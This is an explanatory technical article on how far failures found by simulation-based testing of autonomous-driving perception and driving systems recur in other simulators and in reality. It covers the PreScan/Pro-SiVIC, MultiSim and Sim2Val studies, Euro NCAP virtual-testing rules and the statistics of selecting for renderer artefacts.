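Discarding flaky tests may throw away useful failures. Two members of Amini's team watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests. One contained a physically impossible scene, and 11 showed vehicles behaving erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed plausible driving that differed slightly from run to run, such as a car that hit another in only some runs. Because the sample contained only flaky tests, it can't show how often a simulator produces impossible scenes that recur in every run.

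These verdicts are all for whole driving systems. The neural networks in Pylot and Transfuser gave the same output whenever they received the same input, so Amini and colleagues suspect that the simulator supplied slightly different images, because of timing and the random noise that CARLA and BeamNG add to each frame. They think Transfuser, which turns images into driving commands with a single network, is more sensitive to such changes than Pylot, whose separate controller can correct some errors. No controller corrects a detector's boxes, so the objects it misses might change between runs even when the car's behaviour doesn't.

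Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this variation as a complication in measuring the reality gap, not as part of the gap. A miss that occurs in three of ten simulated runs may still recur on the road, where conditions also vary. But a tester who compares one simulated run with one real run can't tell whether a difference between them comes from a domain gap or from chance.

### The same search in two simulators

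Borg and colleagues tested PeVi, a driver-assistance system that recognises pedestrians with a camera and warns the driver of a likely collision. They ran the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A car drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A genetic algorithm varied both speeds and the pedestrian's starting position and direction, repeatedly combining and altering the most promising cases found so far.

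Forty 150-minute searches produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as a failure if the car and pedestrian came within 1 metre or half a second of each other and PeVi did not detect the pedestrian. There were 229 failures in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

| Scenarios | Fails in the other simulator | Still dangerous, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | No longer dangerous |
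|---|---|---|---|
| 229 PreScan failures | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| 171 PreScan passes | 38 (22%) | 114 | 19 |
| 236 Pro-SiVIC failures | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |
| 164 Pro-SiVIC passes | 0 | 64 | 100 |

The share of failures that recur in the other simulator depends heavily on which one is searched first. Two thirds of the failures found in PreScan did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, while nearly all of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Scenarios that failed in PreScan were only about 1.5 times as likely to fail in Pro-SiVIC as scenarios that passed in PreScan.

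Much of the disagreement between the simulators had little to do with recognising pedestrians. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer dangerous because the car and pedestrian didn't come close enough. Of all the PreScan failures, 123 stayed dangerous in Pro-SiVIC, and PeVi missed the pedestrian again in 78 of those (63%).

The other 45 could still have several causes. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. The sensor models also differed. To isolate the effect of the image, a tester would have to give the detector a single frame of each scene from each simulator, with every object in the same position.

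The failures also followed different patterns in the two simulators. Most Pro-SiVIC failures involved pedestrians who walked in certain directions at more than about 1.2 metres per second, while most PreScan failures involved a fast car. The only clear pattern the simulators shared was that every scenario with a car faster than 72 km/h failed in both. Engineers who used only Pro-SiVIC might have worked on PeVi's response to walking direction, although car speed was the more dependable clue.

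Borg and colleagues argue that it is overly optimistic to expect results to carry over to the real world if they don't carry over to another simulator. This is a sensible default, but it can mislead when only one simulator models the effect that causes the failure. If a detector fails because of glare and the other simulator has no glare, the failure will disappear there but may still recur on the road.

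### Requiring simulators to agree

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. They tested lane-keeping networks on generated roads and grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so the combined estimate is zero if a network never fails in one of them. If it fails on 60% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the estimate is 30%.

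The researchers multiplied the failure rates from two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and compared the result with failure rates from a "digital twin", a third simulator that imitates a particular vehicle, here the Donkey Car. They tested three network designs, each trained in two ways. In four of the six comparisons, the combined estimate correlated better with the twin's failure rates than either simulator's did alone. For DAVE-2 trained on ordinary simulated images, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. No physical car was tested, so these figures measure agreement among three simulators. Multiplying the rates also gives an estimate of zero to a real weakness that only one simulator exposes, so the method can miss real weaknesses while removing false alarms.

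The siblings ran separate searches, so each could spend hours on failures that the other simulator wouldn't reproduce. MultiSim, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane's centre, by similar amounts in both simulators. A third simulator then runs a sample of the failures five times each, and a failure is "valid" only if the car fails all five times.

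On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. Part of MultiSim's advantage over single-simulator searches comes from the counting method. A MultiSim failure has already occurred in two of the three simulators, so it only has to recur in the third to count as valid, while a failure found in one simulator has to recur in two more.

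The results also vary widely around the averages. When BeamNG was paired with Donkey Car, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and about 25% for a network called TCP, which also receives a planned path. The method can filter out failures that appear in only one simulator. In BeamNG, for example, the car often moved into the left lane near the end of the road after a sharp curve. The researchers saw nothing similar in the other two simulators and suspect that a difference in rendering was the cause.

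### What simulators have in common

A detector failure that appears in several simulators is less likely to come from a bug in one of them, but it may still come from something they share. Two simulators can use the same engine or car models, and both can leave out lens flare or simplify headlights. If both omit something that would make the detector fail on real images, tests in both will show the scene as safe.

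To make the comparison fair, Biagiola and colleagues gave every simulator the same scenery, a two-lane road with white and yellow lines on a flat green plane. A network that fails because the plane is more uniform than real grass could fail in all of them, and that agreement would make the failure look confirmed. Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator also both use the Unity engine, but a shared engine doesn't guarantee agreement. In five of the six comparisons, BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with the Donkey Car simulator's than Udacity's did.

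The networks in the MultiSim study were trained on images and steering commands collected in all three simulators, so they may all behave in ways that suit simulated roads. A detector trained on photographs would lack that exposure. Its results might vary more between simulators, or it might fail in all of them because of features that distinguish rendered images from photographs.

### Why a search collects artefacts

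A falsification search keeps any case that scores badly, whatever the cause, so it also collects faults in the simulator. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs from an automated search for driving failures, 31 in the two driving systems under test and three in the simulator, CARLA.

The following illustration shows how strong the effect can be. Let a scene's failure score be

s = w + a,

where a higher score means a worse failure, w is a weakness that the detector also has in reality, and a is specific to the simulator. Suppose w and a are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among scenes with a given score s, the expected value of w is then

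E[w | s] = s × var(w) / (var(w) + var(a)).

The fraction is the covariance of w and s, which equals var(w), divided by the variance of s. If w and a both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. For a scene with a score of 4, the expected weakness and the expected artefact are then both 2. The artefact in an average scene is zero, so the search has unintentionally selected for artefacts.

Suppose also that the detector fails in simulation when s exceeds 2 and in reality when w exceeds 2. A scene with s = 4 then has a 50% chance of failing in reality, and a scene with s just above 2 has a chance of about 8%. Both are well above the 2.3% for scenes in general, so the search is useful even though most of its marginal failures won't recur. The engineer should start with the failures that have the highest s.

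This last piece of advice depends on the normal distribution. If artefacts are rare but enormous, like a street that disappears, they may account for almost all of the worst scores. Someone should therefore inspect the worst-scoring cases before retraining a detector on them.

Chance variation between runs also adds to the number of failures found in simulation. When Amini and colleagues ran each BeamNG test ten times and kept the worst result, 669 tests broke the lane-keeping rule, compared with 240 when they used a single run.

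Averaging scores across simulators reduces only the part of the artefact that the simulators don't share. Suppose half the artefact variance of 1 is common to all simulators and half is specific to each. One simulator still gives a fraction of one half. Averaging the scores from two gives 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%, and adding more can't raise it above 1 / 1.5, or 67%.

To estimate the variances, a tester needs a photograph and a rendering of each of many randomly chosen scenes, because scenes selected by a search would distort the estimates. The score could be 0.5 minus the IoU for the same object in each image. If effects specific to the photographs are unrelated to the simulator's artefacts, the covariance of the real and simulated scores estimates var(w). Subtracting this covariance from the variance of the simulated scores gives an estimate of var(a).

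For example, if the simulated scores have a variance of 0.04 and their covariance with the real scores is 0.01, a quarter of the simulated variance is shared with the real scores. Repeated runs of the same scenes would show how much of the remaining 0.03 is due to chance. Comparing two simulators can't replace comparing a simulator with photographs, because the covariance between simulators also includes any artefacts they share.

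### Diagnosing one missed car

Suppose a search in CARLA returns a frame in which a detector misses a dark blue car 20 metres ahead, half in the shadow of a building. Testing starts with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Repeat the run. The tester runs the detector again on the saved frame, where a different result would point to the detector's own software. Then the tester repeats the whole scenario. If the detector now finds the car in most runs, the miss depends on small differences in position, timing or noise, and the tester should check that the true box lines up with the image. If it misses the car every time, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a consistent artefact is still possible. Two runs are too few. With CARLA's autopilot, they revealed only 37% of the tests whose measurements varied noticeably over ten runs, and five revealed 75%.

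2. Nudge the parameters. The tester moves the car by 10 centimetres, turns it by a degree and shifts the sun slightly. If almost any change makes the miss disappear, it may come from the exact alignment of pixels or from a score close to the threshold, and few real scenes will reproduce it. If the miss persists over a range of positions, that range can become a scenario program for searching real photographs.

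3. Change texture and light. The tester repaints the car, replaces its material and switches off the shadow, one at a time. If the detector finds the car without the shadow, the shadow matters, but it may be a perfectly realistic one. The tester has to look at its edges and darkness before blaming the renderer. If only one paint texture causes the miss, a faulty texture is a good candidate. If nothing helps, the car's shape, its position or the background is more likely to be responsible. Realistic re-rendering is another way to vary the appearance.

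4. Change the renderer. The tester rebuilds the frozen scene in a simulator with a different engine and different car models, so that differences in movement can't affect the result. If the detector finds the car there, the original rendering or 3D model becomes the main suspect, unless the new simulator has left out the difficulty, for instance by drawing a paler shadow. If the detector misses the car again, a fault specific to CARLA is unlikely, though a shared simplification could still be the cause.

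5. Seek a real counterpart. The tester looks for photographs of dark cars half in shadow at about 20 metres, or parks one there. If the detector misses the real car too, the failure has recurred, and moving the car out of the shadow will help to show whether the cause is the same. If it finds the car in a closely matched photograph, this failure was a false alarm, but several more photographs are needed before the tester can dismiss shaded cars in general. If no counterpart turns up, the question stays open, even if the miss survived every earlier check.

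## How safety assessors weigh simulated failures

Road testing alone can't show that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a software change can require new evidence. Regulators and rating organisations therefore accept some simulated results, but they have to decide what those results show about the real car.

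### What 235 studies measured

For their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of peer-reviewed literature and found 4,195 publications since 2018. They kept 235 that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. The categories in the table overlap.

| What the studies did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to reduce the gap | 179 | 76% |
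| Compared simulation with reality directly or in matched cases | 132 | 56% |
| Examined camera perception | 56 | 24% |
| Reported metrics from at least two of four families | 61 | 26% |
| Reported metrics from all four families | 3 | 1% |

The four families are sensor and perception results, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. The 132 comparisons are less relevant than they may seem, because a study can compare real and simulated speeds or image sharpness without checking whether the same tests fail in both. Of the 103 studies that only tried to reduce the gap, 45 made a direct or matched comparison and 15 had no substantive evaluation.

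Many studies use real data, for example to build a simulator from recorded drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that simulated and real tests give the same pass-or-fail result. The results differ only if a difference in the images changes the car's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a detector recognises a pedestrian 0.1 seconds later in reality than in simulation. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres before braking. A car that stopped 5 metres short of the pedestrian in simulation would still pass, but one that stopped 1 metre short would hit the pedestrian.

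Reporting several families of metrics isn't enough either, since a study can measure image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. The mapping can't show how many of the 61 studies tested this. It calls for paired benchmarks, in which researchers would apply the same pass rule to simulated and real runs and publish all four counts. It also calls for each study to state whether its method aims to reduce false alarms or false confidence. Researchers would struggle to compile the four counts from existing work, because 188 of the 235 studies (80%) report no public code, data or other material.

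### What the official tests require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, has published guidelines on assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any application of the results to conditions outside the comparison.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has more specific rules. It divides each scenario into a grid of cells with different speeds and impact positions, and the manufacturer predicts a colour for each cell, from green for the best result to red for the worst. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a protocol that took effect in January 2026, sets out how to base those predictions on simulation:

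1. The manufacturer compares its simulation with its own physical tests.
2. It simulates the scenarios and submits its predictions.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random and tests them with a real car.
4. It compares the physical and simulated results. At least 75% of the tests in each cluster of scenarios must agree closely enough, or it rejects the simulation for that cluster.

For a pedestrian crossing the road, the provisional limits allow real and simulated tests to differ by up to 0.25 seconds in time to collision when automatic braking starts, and by up to 1 metre per second in impact speed. The real and simulated deceleration curves must also score at least 0.5 for similarity. The protocol lines up the two curves at the moment braking starts, so the score largely misses late braking. In the standard range of tests, the limits on timing and impact speed make up for this. In the extended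 range, which varies speeds and impact positions more widely, only the curve score applies.

The 75% rule allows errors to be concentrated in one type of test. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the number of physical tests for each scenario. A manufacturer that used virtual testing for every crossing scenario would face 59 physical tests, and 45 of them would have to agree with the simulation. The simulation could be wrong about 14 of the 15 night-time pedestrian tests and still qualify. Those cells would get the colour the real car earned, but the predictions for untested cells would still come from the same simulation.

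Euro NCAP also excludes cells with a red prediction from the random selection. In the turning scenarios, any collision is red, so the physical tests cover only cases the manufacturer expects the car to pass. These tests can reveal failures the manufacturer didn't expect, but they can't show how often simulated failures recur. In scenarios with more colours, the tests may include predicted low-speed collisions. Manufacturers have a reason to look for false alarms, since a red prediction loses them points.

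### Why these simulations say nothing about camera failures

Euro NCAP's virtual-testing protocol states that "Perfect perception can be assumed in the simulation models." Under its definition, every object in the sensors' idealised field of view has a 100% probability of existing and appears once the sensors would have classified it. The simulation may therefore include a normal delay, but it never includes a failure to detect a person in that field of view. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that a 2026 revision of the protocol still permits idealised perception.

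A manufacturer that uses this option doesn't need to render an image or run a detector. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian, the cause must be its decisions, brakes or movement, or the assumed delay. If it stops in time, this shows only that the car can avoid a collision when its camera works. Neither result is evidence about missed pedestrians, false boxes or badly placed boxes.

The physical tests use the car's real sensors, so when their results match a simulation that assumed perfect perception, the sensors evidently worked well enough in those tests. But the pedestrian is a standard dummy, and a detector that finds it may still miss a person in unusual clothing.

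Euro NCAP deals with this through what it calls robustness layers, variations added to the basic scenarios. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that their purpose is to reward systems that work under realistic variation as well as in idealised tests. Manufacturers can use simulation to predict the effect of small changes in another road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading. For layers that concern perception, they must supply data from real driving instead. These layers include:

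- road users of a different type or appearance
- rain, fog, and dirt or ice
- darkness, low sun and headlamp glare
- street clutter and changes in what blocks the view

Euro NCAP doesn't plan to physically test these layers, although it can request physical tests for darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and blocked views. If a detector misses a rendered cyclist in low sun, the manufacturer therefore can't use that simulation as evidence for or against the car's rating. It can use the result to decide which real recordings to examine.

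### Using simulation to estimate a real failure rate

Sometimes an assessor needs only the average failure rate, for example to judge whether a detector fails on fewer than 15% of scenes, and doesn't need to know which failures recur. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imperfect simulator can improve the estimate of a real-world average. It uses control variates, a standard statistical method that reduces the random error in a measurement that is difficult to obtain by using a correlated one that is easier to obtain.

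Suppose a tester has real and simulated results for n scenes, and simulated results alone for another k scenes. Let F̄ be the average real result, Ḡ the average simulated result for the same n scenes, and Ḡ′ the average for the other k. The estimate of the real average is

F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′),

where β is a coefficient that the tester calculates from the pairs. If the detector fails less often in the paired simulations than in the others, the paired scenes were probably easier than usual, and the formula raises the estimate.

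Take the two-by-two table again, with 1,000 photographed scenes and their renderings: 130 real failures, 100 simulated ones and 40 scenes that fail in both. The tester renders another 99,000 scenes from the same kind of traffic, and the detector fails on 12% of them. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a pass, the covariance of the real and simulated results is 0.04 − 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.027, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The best β is very close to 0.027 / 0.09 = 0.3. The estimated real failure rate is therefore

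0.13 − 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.136, or 13.6%.

To see how much this helps, let F and G be the real and simulated results for one scene. The variance of the estimate is

Var(F − βG) / n + β² Var(G) / k.

With plentiful simulated runs, k is very large and the second term almost disappears. Setting β to Cov(F, G) / Var(G) then leaves

(1 − ρ²) Var(F) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Photographs alone give a variance of Var(F) / n, so simulation multiplies the variance by about 1 − ρ². When k is limited, Luo and colleagues show that the factor is 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n).

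In the example, ρ² is only 0.07, so the variance falls by about 7%. The 99,000 renderings reduce it roughly as much as 76 more photographed scenes would. But a failure in this simulator makes a real failure four times as likely, which would be very useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses. Even if all 100 simulated failures recurred, the variance would fall by only about 74%, because the simulator would still miss 30 real failures.

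Luo and colleagues obtained larger reductions in variance with measurements of driving. They used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and compared real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle. With 138 paired drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations, the variance of the estimated average distance fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have required 807 drives for the same precision. But the recording probably fixes much of the distance to other vehicles, so it is easier to reproduce than a detector's mistakes.

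The method helped much less with a four-legged robot, reducing the variance by less than 1%. The robot's real and simulated errors in following speed commands had a correlation of just 0.07. The researchers then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% below the original, partly because they used 50 of the 200 pairs for training and couldn't reuse them in the estimate.

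A simulator that is too harsh doesn't bias the result, because its harshness affects both simulated averages and cancels out. But both sets of scenes must come from the same distribution. Suppose the tester took the extra 99,000 scenes from a falsification search in which the detector failed 60% of the time. The formula would give 0.13 − 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.60) = 0.28, more than twice the rate in the photographs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenes and that their analysis assumes otherwise.

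Control variates can't show whether a particular rendered failure would recur on a real image, because the calculation uses only averages. If the failure has no matching photograph, the tester knows only that 40% of such failures recurred among the pairs. The method also doesn't require failures to recur, since the variance depends on the square of the correlation. A strong negative correlation would reduce the variance just as much as a positive one, although the detector would then tend to fail in reality on the scenes it passed in simulation.

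An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 5% of pedestrians appear at night and a detector misses 40% of them but none of those who appear by day, its overall miss rate is only 2%. Luo and colleagues stress that testers also need to measure rare, extreme results and target known failure modes, neither of which their method does.

### A lead for engineers or evidence of safety

For an engineer, a simulated failure is a lead to check. Suppose checking one takes a day, while finding a similar weakness in road recordings takes ten days. Simulation then saves time if more than one lead in ten recurs. If 40% recur, engineers would need an average of two and a half days to find each real weakness. By this standard, the GoMentum failures were well worth checking, since five of eight track runs were unsafe again.

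A false alarm usually wastes the time an engineer spends checking it. It does more harm if the team retrains the detector on a renderer artefact without checking. If the simulated search misses a real weakness, road recordings or track tests may still expose it, unless the team treats the lack of failures in simulation as proof of safety and cancels them.

In a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, simulated passes matter as much as simulated failures. If a detector misses no one in 3,000 independent simulated scenes, an assessor can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scenes in the simulator. But if the simulator reproduces only half of the real failures, the real rate could be as high as 1 in 500. Running more simulated scenes can't show what share of real failures the simulator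 reproduces. To estimate that share, the assessor needs real counterparts of the simulated scenes, including those the detector passed.

False confidence in a safety case can put a dangerous car on the road. False alarms are less serious, but they can lead to needless retesting or the rejection of a sound system, and might delay an update that fixes another defect. To guard against false confidence, an assessor could make the simulated test stricter than the real requirement, for example by requiring an IoU of 0.6 in simulation to support a claim about an IoU of 0.5 on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria reasonable when false confidence is the worse error, provided testers also report the extra false alarms.

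The two uses also call for different responses to an unexplained failure. An engineer with hundreds of leads can reasonably drop one that looks like a renderer artefact. In a safety case, someone who dismisses a failure as an artefact should have evidence from real images, and without it the assessor should leave the verdict open. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using such unresolved cases to decide which physical tests to run next.

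Retraining a detector can make earlier comparisons of its behavior in simulation and reality out of date. An engineer can rerun the scenes that failed to see whether the new version passes, but an assessor also needs to know whether it still behaves similarly in both settings, which may require new photographs or track tests.
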